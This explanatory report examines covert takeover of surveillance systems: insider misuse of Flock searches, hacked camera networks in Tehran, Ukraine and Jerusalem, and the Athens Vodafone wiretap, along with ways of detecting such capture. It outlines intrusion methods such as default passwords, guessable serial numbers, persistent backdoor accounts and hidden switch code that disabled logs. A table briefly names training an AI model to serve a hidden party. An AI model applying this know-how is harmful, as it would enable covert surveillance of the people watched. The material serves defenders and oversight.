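# Covert capture of AI-enabled surveillance systems, and how it can be detected

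## What is covert capture of a surveillance system, and what does AI change?

A surveillance system is the set of sensors, networks, stored data, analysis software and user accounts used to watch people, vehicles or communications. A town's system, for example, includes its street cameras and the login of the officer who searches their footage. A system is AI-enabled if it uses machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples, to recognise, search, link or flag what the sensors collect. Law or written policy normally sets out which people and bodies may direct the system and whom they answer to. These make up its authorised chain of command.

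Covert capture means that someone outside that chain secretly controls some function of a surveillance system. The captor could be a foreign intelligence service, a supplier, or a police officer looking up an estranged wife. The system often keeps working for its owner, who then has no obvious reason to look for an intruder.

### One sighting, and who should control it

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The British Home Office has published detailed instructions for using it at ports. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) divides the process into six technical stages, and the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) assign people to them.

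Before switching on any camera, staff compile a watchlist of faces for which the system raises an alert. Here it includes people under a deportation order and people wanted for immigration offences. An authorising officer, a civil servant of at least Grade 7, must approve the criteria. Staff then load the list from an encrypted memory stick no more than 24 hours before the start.

The camera films whoever walks through a marked-out zone. Software finds each face in the picture, and a model turns it into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the face's features. The software compares this template with those on the watchlist and computes a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, the operator gets an alert. The police force that supplies the equipment has its own engineers set it up and tune it. The threshold must be above 0.64, the level at which the National Physical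 Laboratory detected no bias.

People make the decisions from there on. A police officer reviews the alert, then an immigration officer reviews it, and another officer approaches the traveller and decides what to do. The operator logs every alert, and a "Silver" commander can stop the deployment at any time. If a face produces no alert, the system immediately deletes that face's template.

A car leaves a longer trail when it passes a licence-plate reader, a camera that records number plates with the time and place. The Atlanta company Flock Safety operates a very large network of these cameras. Thousands of police agencies in 49 US states can search and share its data, according to Rankin and Lauer's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). The camera sends each sighting over a network to storage. The standard retention period has been 30 days, but Flock is cutting it to seven.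 An officer with a user account can search for a plate and see where cameras recorded the car. Administrators manage the accounts and permissions. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says customers control the data. He told NPR that cities "have control over how long it's stored" and over who shares it, as quoted in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

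The organisation responsible for a surveillance system seldom runs all of it. Immigration Enforcement relies on another force's engineers. According to the technology news site 404 Media, overseas gig workers help build Flock's AI by labelling footage, so people far from any police department see the images.

### Seeing, directing, altering, blinding

Covert capture takes four forms. A captor may see what the system collects, by watching live feeds or reading stored sightings. They may direct the system by running searches, turning a camera or adding a name to a watchlist. They may alter records or alerts, so that the rightful users act on false information. Or they may blind the system by stopping it from registering a particular person, place or period.

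One fault can make several of these possible. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes at least 60 Flock cameras that anyone could view online without a password. The reporter stood at a crossing in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. The cameras' administrator panels were open too, so a stranger could have downloaded 30 days of video, read the logs and changed the settings. Capturing the cameras would have taken little effort, though the exposure does not prove that anyone did.

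The word "covert" matters more for blinding than for the other forms, because blinding can also be obvious. Vandals have attacked Flock cameras in at least 36 states, according to an NPR count published by OPB, and it is easy to notice when someone has sawn a camera off its pole. But if someone deletes a watchlist entry, the operator sees no alerts, just as on a day when no wanted person comes through. Setting the threshold too high has the same effect, and the Home Office's figure of 0.64 is only a minimum, so it does not prevent this.

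Immigration Enforcement has a partial check. Staff can put their own faces on a "Blue Watchlist", walk past the camera and count how often the system recognises them. The test is meant to measure accuracy, but it would also reveal a general loss of sensitivity, though not one missing name. Under a rule that protects travellers' privacy, templates that produce no alert are deleted, so an investigator could not look for evidence of blinding by running the day's crowd through the software again.

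### What does not count, and what nearly does

Much unpopular surveillance involves no capture. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police have used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars, and that some searches mentioned a target's race or signs of political affiliation. If the department's rules allow such a search, the objection is to the rules and the people who made them, and calling it capture would obscure who is responsible.

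Capture also differs from plain data theft, because a captor can keep using a working function of the system, while a thief has only a copy of data that goes out of date. In September 2026 hackers examined a stolen Flock camera and found a lot on it, but a former Secret Service cybercrime expert saw no sign that they had compromised the company's wider cloud network, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*. On that account, the incident was the theft of one device. It would become capture if something on the device gave the hackers access to the network.

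Cases in which an official exceeds his authority are harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reports the arrest of a Florida officer over more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026. He had a valid account and could lawfully use it for police work. It helps to judge the search rather than the person. Nobody entitled to direct the system wanted these searches, so he was acting outside the chain of command when he made them.

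Unapproved access can also look the same as approved access. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August 2026 after accusations that they had looked up friends and relatives and had let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. If the department had signed a sharing agreement with that agency, the officer's use of the cameras might have been authorised.

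People can also be watched without their knowledge by someone who has permission to do so. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* reports that Flock employees viewed cameras at a Jewish community centre in Atlanta, including those covering a pool and children's gymnastics classes, and showed the feeds to police departments in sales demonstrations. The company replied that its staff had "the city's explicit permission". The families presumably didn't know. But surveillance is covert in the sense used here when it is hidden from the people responsible for the system, so whether this case qualifies depends on whether the city's permission actually covered sales demonstrations.

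### What AI adds for the captor

Until recently, the volume of surveillance video limited what anyone could do with it. A network of 500 cameras records 84,000 hours of footage in a week. One person watching at normal speed for eight hours every working day would need about forty years to watch it all. City networks can produce petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, of video a day (Yu 2025, *LAVA*).

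Natural-language video search removes most of that labour. Axis' *Free-text search* (2026), a white paper from a camera manufacturer, describes one version. The camera tracks each moving object and picks one cropped image to represent it. A model with more than 2.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) converts the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises shape, pattern and colour. The server stores the vector. When a user types "a person in a red sweater", the model converts the words into a vector too, and the server ranks the stored objects by how close their vectors are to it. The user gets thumbnails with the camera, time and date.

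Nobody has to label red sweaters beforehand, because the model learned which words go with which images from billions of pictures paired with text. If the server computes the image vectors continuously in the background, a search does little more than compare numbers. But the model works on cropped stills, so it is bad at recognising actions such as running or stealing and may miss the surroundings altogether. It is also bad at counting.

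Yu's LAVA takes a plain-language query and returns the complete path of a vehicle or other traffic target through the video. Flock's 2025 search product returned a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). With Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, an officer can search for "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", including on other agencies' cameras where sharing is enabled.

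A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, can search for people or vehicles without a description. WIRED's reporters reconstructed it from exposed files, and The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises their findings. Fourteen of the ready-made prompts the reporters examined required no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the software returns people or vehicles that fit. It can then attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate. Flock says the tool is still in development with a small group of police partners and may change.

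All this makes a single account far more valuable to anyone who steals, borrows or abuses it. Someone with a stolen password used to have to watch the footage to find what they wanted, but the system can now find it for them. Governments have noticed. CTech's *How Israel's AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence* relays a Financial Times report that Russian engineers temporarily shut down parts of Vladimir Putin's security camera network, then cut them off from the internet, after reports that Israel had mined hacked traffic cameras in Tehran before the killing of Iran's leader.

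Many cameras now also run the model on their own chips, which engineers call edge computing, instead of sending pictures to a data centre for processing. In *The seven key trends that are shaping the video surveillance market*, Owen Kell, an analyst at the market research firm Memoori, puts cameras with on-device deep learning at 23% of global shipments in 2024 and projects 64% by 2030. These cameras send out the results of their analysis along with images. An industry standard, ONVIF's *Profile M*, specifies common formats for this extra data, covering faces, bodies, vehicles, licence plates and location.

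An intruder who intercepts the feed therefore gets identities as well as pictures. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that the security researcher Matt Brown took apart a license plate reader, then found more than 150 of them streaming openly on the internet, each sending the plate, make and model of cars along with the video. 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool* reports that a privacy advocate later built a tool that turned exposed streams into a spreadsheet of passing cars. Faces are somewhat better protected than plates, which are readable text. A face template works only with the algorithm that made it, so an intruder needs matching software to use it.

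AI may also reduce the number of people who could notice something wrong. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts* reported that London's Metropolitan Police planned to go from four live facial recognition deployments a week to as many as ten while losing 1,400 officers and 300 staff. Computer Weekly also reports that the force is now fixing cameras to lampposts and having officers monitor them remotely, although it activates them only when officers are present. The staffing figures do not show that any misuse went unchallenged, and the Home Office's port procedure still puts several people between an alert and an arrest. The evidence is stronger for searches of stored data, where one officer can do alone what used to take a team.

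### What AI adds for the defender

Software can also check every use, which a supervisor in a control room could not do. Axis records each search phrase with the user's identity, and administrators can inspect these records. Flock is making its audit tool compulsory for police customers by January 2027. The tool flags abnormal searching and locks the user out until the department reviews the activity, and officers will have to link each search to a case code. These checks can work. Rankin and Lauer note that Savannah learned of its employees' misuse through the voluntary version of Flock's tool.

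But the Florida searches continued for about 21 months, so recording searches doesn't protect people until someone acts on the records. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which litigates against plate readers, calls Flock's changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for. He wants judges to decide instead. The Next Web adds that Flock designed its controls around searches started by a person, and that such oversight may miss leads that software generates on its own.

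A more basic limit is that a search log covers the search screen. Someone who reads the stream straight from an exposed camera never logs in and leaves no entry there. AI raises the value of capture by almost any route, then, while automated checking helps mainly against the misuse of accounts. Which control point an attacker goes for matters a great deal to the defender:

| Route | Control point under attack | What the captor mainly gains |
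|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into cameras from outside | Sensor and network | Seeing, sometimes blinding |
| Intrusion into lawful intercept equipment, with which a telephone or internet company copies communications to the authorities under a legal order | The step that ties each interception to an order | Seeing and directing |
| Insider misuse and informal sharing | User account and search screen | Seeing and directing |
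| Access that a manufacturer or supplier keeps | Administrator rights, software updates, cloud storage | Potentially all four forms |
| Tampering with the AI model, including training it to serve a hidden party | Model, threshold and alerts | Altering and blinding |

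## How do outsiders take over camera networks?

Israeli intelligence reportedly had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years before an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from two news reports. The Financial Times published the first, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). The Associated Press (AP) followed later in March with an investigation that SecurityWeek reprinted as *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*.

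### What happened in Tehran

Iran's government installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. The most recent wave, in January 2026, ended in a crackdown that killed many thousands of people. In the subway, the authorities use facial recognition to identify women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. The network was meant to let the state pick individuals out of a crowd and identify them, which is also what a foreign intelligence service wants to do.

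Iranians had known for years that the cameras were insecure. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuses inside Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and it posted gigabytes of video and internal data on Telegram. During the 12-day war of June 2025, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary cited by the AP, Israel used Tehran's cameras to find and bomb a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media, "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel."

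Khamenei died five months later. It is not clear why the cameras were still running. If officials had switched them off, the government would have lost its own view of the streets during a period of unrest, and they may have thought that was the greater danger. They may also have believed that they had fixed the problem.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the intruders encrypted the images and sent them to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. A person briefed on the operation also told the AP that almost all the traffic cameras had been compromised for years and that the data went to servers in Israel. Neither that person nor the AP's other source, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation, had permission to speak to the press. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the AP's questions.

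So the claims about how extensive the access was, how long it lasted and where the footage went all come from anonymous sources. The two accounts match closely, but the reporters may have spoken to the same people, in which case the second report adds little confirmation. The earlier leaks and Nabavian's warning, which are independent of those sources, make it credible that somebody had broken into the network, but they can't show that Israel had access to nearly all of it for years.

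### What the cameras contributed to the killing

According to the anonymous sources, one camera near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices, was especially useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms then added details to files on these men, including their home addresses, hours of duty, routes to work and the officials they usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a record a "pattern of life". It can help them predict where an official will be, since a guard who turns up for work suggests that the person he guards will be there too.

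Neither report identifies the software or says how much of this work it did unaided. The Financial Times says that tracking a single target used to be laborious because people had to confirm sightings by eye and discard false ones, and that Israel had automated the task in recent years. The traffic cameras may have had no analysis software, but Israel could run its own models on any footage it received. Even an old camera can therefore become part of an AI-enabled system without its owner's knowledge.

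The cameras were one of hundreds of intelligence streams and probably not the decisive one. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is at the location. Israel had information from the hacked cameras and mobile phone networks, which one source said showed that the meeting was going ahead as planned. But both of the Financial Times' sources said the CIA had a human source, which the newspaper describes as more concrete. Israel also disrupted parts of about a dozen phone masts near Pasteur Street, so that phones seemed busy and the bodyguards could not receive a warning.

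This leaves the cameras a narrower but still important role. They apparently helped Israel learn the routines of the compound long before the strike, and they may have helped to confirm who was there on the day. Speaking about such operations in general, Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, told the AP that seeing a person's face on a screen makes it easier to decide to strike. Nobody has publicly shown that the strike would have failed without the cameras.

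How Israel got in is also unknown. Matt Brown, the researcher who took apart a licence-plate reader, told Scientific American he suspects that the cameras were on a private network unreachable from the open internet. An intelligence service facing such a network could buy the same camera models, take them apart in a laboratory and look for flaws that no one else has found. Sanctions would have made this easier, because Iran struggles to buy current hardware and often relies on Chinese electronics, older systems and pirated copies of Windows. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer in California who has studied cameras for years, told the AP of a simpler possibility, that one disloyal insider can give outsiders access to even an isolated network.

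### Weaknesses that recur

Most camera intrusions take much less effort than laboratory attacks. An IP camera, which sends its pictures over a computer network, is a small computer that owners tend to install and forget. Some owners put cameras on the internet with no password, and strangers can find them through specialised search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices. Other cameras still have the password the manufacturer set, so an intruder can try a short list of common default passwords.

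Old firmware is a related problem. Manufacturers issue new versions of firmware, the software built into a device, when researchers discover flaws, but a new version protects only the cameras whose owners install it. In October 2026 Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned about two critical flaws in cameras and video recorders made by Dahua, one of China's largest manufacturers of surveillance equipment. Both flaws let an intruder get past the login and had been public since 2021.

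Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* that the same warning covered a weakness many owners would not suspect. A firewall normally stops strangers on the internet from connecting to a camera in a home or office, but it also stops the owner from checking the camera from a phone. Manufacturers commonly solve this by having the camera contact the company's own server. The owner enters the camera's serial number or other identifier in an app, and the server connects the app to the camera. The identifier then works as an address, so anyone who knows it can at least try to connect to the camera, even if it is behind a firewall.

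Dahua's serial numbers follow predictable patterns, according to CERT-UA, so hackers can guess them in large quantities and see which ones belong to connected cameras. They can find a camera this way even if its owner has never shared the number. To get into it, they must still guess a weak password or use one of the old flaws. CERT-UA had found cases in which hackers got in, changed the settings and created accounts for themselves. It did not say how many devices were taken over, when this happened, or who the hackers were.

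The problem is wider than one company. In 2019 Marrapese found critical flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells that used a similar connection scheme. Dozens of brands sold them, but a few Chinese manufacturers had built them with shared software, so a single mistake affected many brands. In some cases he could take complete control of a camera without its password. An owner cannot change the identifier, even by replacing the firmware. Some suppliers also use customers' cameras to relay other people's connections, and anyone who monitors a relay could pick up passwords and video from strangers' homes.

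Large organisations often avoid all this by keeping their cameras on a private network. Brown told Scientific American that cameras on such networks often require no password, because the designers assume that no intruder will reach them. Getting in is the hard part, and an intruder who manages it may be able to access every camera. A breach of a central server or administrator account can also expose many cameras at once, as happened at the camera company Verkada in 2021.

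In June and July 2026, an unidentified attacker combined several of these weaknesses to take over more than 14,530 Dahua devices in 35 days, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, according to the security company Hunt.io (SecurityWeek, *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia*). The attacker guessed passwords, used the flaws from 2021 and in some cases went through Dahua's cloud service. On 1,923 cameras, the attacker also added a back-door account that still works after the owner changes the password and, on most firmware versions, after a factory reset.

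Hunt.io could examine the operation because the attacker had left 2,616 files on a publicly accessible server. The company judges with moderate confidence that the tools were meant to give a third party access, but it could not establish who that was or what the cameras would be used for. No one knows whether these intrusions are connected to the ones CERT-UA described.

Owners can close most of these routes. The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, advise them in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026) to keep cameras off the open internet and reach them through an encrypted connection, put them on a separate part of the network, update the firmware, and require a second proof of identity besides the password. Staff who only need to watch the video should not use the administrator's account. The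 services also recommend pointing cameras away from roads, ports and loading areas, or blurring those parts of the picture, which limits what an intruder can see after getting in.

### Hacked cameras in war

The Dutch services gave that advice because, they say, at least one Russian intelligence service systematically spies through IP cameras in the Netherlands, in other EU and NATO countries and in Ukraine. The Russian service runs image recognition software on the video to search for military vehicles and their cargo. As in the Tehran case, the intruder supplies the AI, and the owner may have only an ordinary camera watching a car park.

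AIVD and MIVD report that the Russian service has in some cases used cameras to locate Ukrainian soldiers, and that Russia then used this information to try to kill them and destroy their equipment. Outside Ukraine, AIVD and MIVD have seen Russia use camera footage only for espionage, not for military attacks, but they warn that its units could use the same methods in a future conflict.

The services found a small number of compromised cameras along military routes in the Netherlands, according to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*. Three days after the advisory of 10 July 2026, the Dutch government summoned the Russian ambassador. NL Times' *Netherlands summons Russian ambassador over Russia's hacking of military supply routes* (2026) reports that France, Germany and Finland did the same over related concerns about espionage and sabotage.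 Moscow has repeatedly denied conducting malicious cyber operations against Western countries. Outsiders cannot check the Dutch evidence because it comes from secret intelligence, but the two services published their findings under their own names, while the sources in the Tehran case were anonymous.

In May 2025, 21 agencies from 11 countries issued a joint warning about unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The warning, *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (NSA and partner agencies, 2025), dates the unit's large-scale campaign against cameras to as early as March 2022, the month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The unit tried known default passwords and guessed others. A successful attempt gave it a still picture from the camera and technical details such as the resolution.

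The agencies had a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit had targeted. Ukraine accounted for 81% of the attempts, Romania for 9.9% and Poland for 4%, with most of the rest in Hungary and Slovakia. The other four countries all border Ukraine, and the same unit was hacking transport companies for train schedules and shipping manifests. The agencies conclude that it "likely" used cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track aid entering Ukraine. The locations of the targeted cameras support this conclusion, although the percentages count attempts, not successes. The unit also used municipal traffic cameras through legitimate services. If a city makes that footage public, viewing it is not capture, even when military intelligence does it.

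After a missile attack on Kyiv on 2 January 2024, Ukraine's domestic security service, the SBU, announced that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras on residential buildings. People had installed them to watch the street and parking areas. The hackers changed the viewing angles and streamed the video to YouTube. *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine*, an article in the surveillance trade publication IPVM, recounts that one owner had noticed his camera moving on its own but thought little of it. After the attack, he saw its footage on Telegram, showing an air defence battery firing outside his window. IPVM called it the first known hacking of cameras as part of a military strike.

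The SBU said that Russia used the two cameras to prepare and adjust strikes on the city. In 2023, the Ukrainian journalist Yuri Butusov argued that a fixed camera can watch a place continuously, which Russian satellites cannot do. Someone who counts the interceptor missiles leaving one position can estimate how many remain. IPVM adds that a commander could attack when the battery has to reload. The SBU did not publish evidence that Russian commanders timed the January attack this way.

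Iran has used the same technique against Israel. Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, can observe hostile activity across its own networks, and its *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* gives a timeline. On 13 May 2025, a hacking group that the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry set up a server. On 17 June, the group used that server to reach another compromised machine, which held live video from cameras in Jerusalem. Iran launched missiles at the city on 23 June, and that day Israeli authorities said Iranian forces were using hacked cameras to adjust their aim.

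AWS writes that the timing was no coincidence. The Israeli statement makes the link much more plausible, though the dates alone would not prove it, since the two countries were already at war. The Financial Times reports a somewhat different use, saying that Iran hacked the Jerusalem cameras to see the damage in real time because Israel had censored such pictures from broadcasts. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker needs to know where one missile fell to correct the next.

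AWS describes a second case, in which another group with suspected Iranian links got into the cameras aboard a ship in August 2022. In January 2024 the group searched for a particular vessel's location data, and five days later Houthi forces fired a missile at that vessel, without effect. The clues to the target came from the location data, and the published timeline does not show that the shipboard cameras helped.

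Attempts to break into cameras increased again when the war of 2026 began. Within hours, Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, saw a sharp rise in Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait. Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Attacks on Surveillance Cameras Linked to Iranian Hackers* adds Cyprus and parts of Lebanon, and identifies the targeted devices as made by Dahua and Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer. Check Point's researchers suggest that defenders could treat such a surge as an early sign of a physical attack. Israel's National Cyber Directorate said in March that it had warned hundreds of camera owners.

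### A cartel in Mexico City

Criminal groups, as well as states, take over surveillance systems. In 2018, while the FBI was investigating the drug cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, someone connected to the cartel told an agent on the case that the cartel had hired a hacker who offered a menu of services for breaking into phones and other devices. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published this account in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025).

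The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy and picked out some who might interest the cartel, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's mobile number to obtain the phone's location and a list of calls made and received. According to the FBI, the hacker also used Mexico City's cameras to follow the attaché and identify who the attaché was meeting. The case agent said that the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and that it killed some of them.

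The cameras could show what the phone's location data could not, such as who sat down with its owner at a café. The audit does not mention any AI in this case, and the hacker may not have needed it to follow one known person whose phone gave their location.

The audit does not explain how the hacker reached the cameras. The hacker may have broken in from outside, but could also have bought a login or paid an operator, which would count as insider help. A person linked to the cartel told the story to an agent, and the FBI passed it to the auditors, who do not present independent proof of each step. Still, the auditors used it to illustrate a threat that some FBI and CIA officials call "existential".

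### How common is it?

In nearly all these cases the cameras kept working for their owners, who learned of the intrusion from somebody else, if at all. Tehran's authorities could read about the intrusion into their cameras on Telegram. The man in Kyiv noticed the only visible symptom, that the camera had moved, but understandably ignored it, because cameras sometimes do move. The owners were also unlike traditional espionage targets. Their cameras were valuable because of their position, and someone who installs a camera above a parking space has no military secrets and so has little reason to think that a foreign army would want the picture.

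It is much harder to say how many other cameras are in the same state. Marrapese told the AP that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected feeds, including nearly 2,000 in Iran. Analysts put the number of security cameras worldwide at more than one billion, so the scan found about 0.3% of them. But this figure counts exposed feeds, some of which may have no uninvited viewer and others dozens. It also leaves out cameras that have a password but run five-year-old firmware, which an intruder could enter without much trouble.

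Counts of attacks have a different defect because they don't show how many succeeded. Check Point (2026), for example, reports that attempts to attack Hikvision cameras in Israel rose by 1,200% during the war of June 2025. Ukraine's figures measure precautions. Its security service, the SBU, had blocked about 10,000 cameras by January 2024 because Russia could have used them. By October 2026 it had identified and secured about 40,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Antoniuk. Nobody has said how many of those had been hacked.

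The known cases are also a skewed sample. They came to light because the hackers published what they took or left a server open, or because officials chose to disclose them, so these figures leave out any captor who stays quiet and makes no mistakes. Ukraine and the Netherlands also have good reasons to publicise Russian intrusions that don't apply to intrusions they carry out themselves.

The uncertainty is greatest for the most important networks, because internet scans find only cameras that are reachable from the internet, and city systems like Tehran's are often supposed to be closed. If Brown's guess about Tehran is right, its traffic cameras would have been missing from every public scan during the years Israel was reportedly watching through them.

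## How can a wiretap system built for police serve someone else?

Whoever broke into Tehran's cameras had to pick out the useful ones from among thousands. A telephone network already has a place from which to listen to any chosen customer, because governments require one, an arrangement engineers call lawful intercept. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires phone companies to help the police set up a wiretap or obtain call records when they have a court order or other legal authority. It also prohibits interception without that authority, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. The equipment itself cannot enforce that prohibition.

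### From court order to copied call

*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains how lawful intercept works in telephone switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A switch is the computer that connects one phone to another.

An investigator gets a warrant from a court and gives it to the phone company. An employee there enters the customer's number in a management program, which sets up the tap in the switch. Whenever the customer makes or receives a call, software in the switch copies the conversation into a second stream and sends that stream to a phone line the police use. The original call goes through as usual.

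The management program keeps a list of the taps that employees have requested, and the switch keeps a list of the taps that are running. An auditor can compare the two lists. A running tap with no matching request is a strong sign that somebody set it up without authority.

The court is involved only in the first step. The switch has no way to check for a warrant, and it copies the calls of any number on its list. Someone who controls the switch can therefore start a tap without the warrant, the employee or the management program. They can also listen to the copied calls, because the encryption between a mobile phone and the nearest base station does not extend into the company's core network.

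### The prime minister's phone

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, upgraded its Ericsson switches. The new release included the software that copies calls, so the switches could now tap phones. But Vodafone had not bought the optional management program, which left its staff with no screen for ordering or viewing taps.

In 2004 unknown people used the dormant function to tap phones. They registered five mobile phones in June and nine more on 4 August. Between 4 and 10 August they installed their own software in three of Vodafone's exchanges, and by 11 August, two days before the opening ceremony of the Athens Olympics, they had entered the numbers to tap. From then on, the exchange sent a copy of any call on a tapped phone to one of the 14 "shadow" phones they had registered, where somebody could listen to it or record it. The software also sent the shadow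 phones text messages with the location of the tapped phone.

The intruders tapped about 100 people, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists, members of civil rights groups and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Investigators have never found a recording, so nobody can say how many of the calls anyone listened to.

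Ericsson built these switches to run for decades without a restart, so engineers must be able to change the software while it is running. The intruders used this ability to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch so that it started taps directly. They kept their list of numbers in a part of its memory hidden from the other programs, and changed the command that lists active programs to leave theirs out. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders also tampered with the command that technicians use to check whether code has changed. A disguised instruction let them switch off the log of commands, along with the alarm that should have sounded when the log stopped.

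The management screen that Vodafone lacked would probably not have shown the taps, because taps started directly in the switch never pass through the management program. Comparing the program's list of taps with the switch's own list would have helped only if the switch had reported its list accurately, and the intruders controlled what it reported.

The intruders gave themselves away by accident when they updated their software on 24 January 2005. The update prevented text messages from another phone company from being delivered, and the switch automatically produced a failure report. Vodafone thought the fault was unusual but fairly harmless and asked Ericsson to look into it.

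Ericsson's investigators examined the switch's memory dumps, which are complete copies of its programs and data made at regular intervals, mainly for repairs. The intruders had disguised the live system but not these copies. The investigators found two areas full of phone numbers, then the hidden programs, which they reconstructed as the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code. Older dumps showed when the taps had been running and which calls they had covered.

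Vodafone could have found the taps much earlier from data it already had. Each time a minister made or took a call, a call to a shadow phone began at the same moment, and a statistical analysis of the call records might have revealed the pattern. Phone companies run such analyses to study their customers, and Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend giving the same tools to security staff. They also recommend keeping the monitoring on a separate computer that an intruder in the switch cannot alter.

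### The evidence that went missing

Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March 2005. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later said the company had to react immediately. If Vodafone had left the software running, the police could have located the shadow phones while they were in use.

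The shadow phones made their last calls no later than 4 March, three days before the shutdown, according to the chronology published with Prevelakis and Spinellis's article. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the shutdown almost certainly warned the intruders, but the intruders may have been warned earlier or noticed that engineers were studying the fault. The police might have missed them even if Vodafone had waited.

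Vodafone lost much of the other evidence through routine housekeeping. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days because the company needed the disk space for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs and, contrary to company policy, nobody had kept backups. The company also destroyed the visitor sign-in books for one exchange when their six-month retention period ended. According to a state report, the last person to access that exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge.

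Koronias took the matter to the prime minister's office instead of the police or the independent communications privacy authority. The authorities did not handle it much better. The police interviewed employees but did not seize equipment, apparently because they feared disrupting the phone network. The privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of network planning at Vodafone, died in an apparent suicide on 9 March 2005, the day after the order to remove the software. His family disputes that he killed himself. Some people have supposed that he helped the intruders and others that he discovered them, but when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had established any connection between him and the taps.

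There were two main theories about who did it. Some suspected insiders, because few people know how to program these switches and many of those who do had worked for Intracom Telecom, an Athens company that wrote software for Ericsson. One of the tapped exchanges was on Intracom's campus. Others suspected an American intelligence agency, because the locations of the phones matched apartments and other property under the US embassy's control. Prevelakis and Spinellis did not endorse or reject either theory. In 2015, according to Greek press reports, a judge in Athens issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had worked at the embassy. The warrant made the American theory a formal accusation but did not prove it.

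### Salt Typhoon

The Athens intruders tapped about 100 phones through one company. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal revealed a far larger campaign by a Chinese state-backed group that American officials call Salt Typhoon. The group entered around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The White House confirmed that the group had entered at least nine American companies, National Law Review reports.

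The most careful official account of the intrusions is a joint statement issued in November 2024 by the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. According to the statement, the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (most of them in government or politics), and copied some of the data that American investigators had requested from the companies under court orders. The following month, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had got into the equipment that carriers maintain under CALEA.

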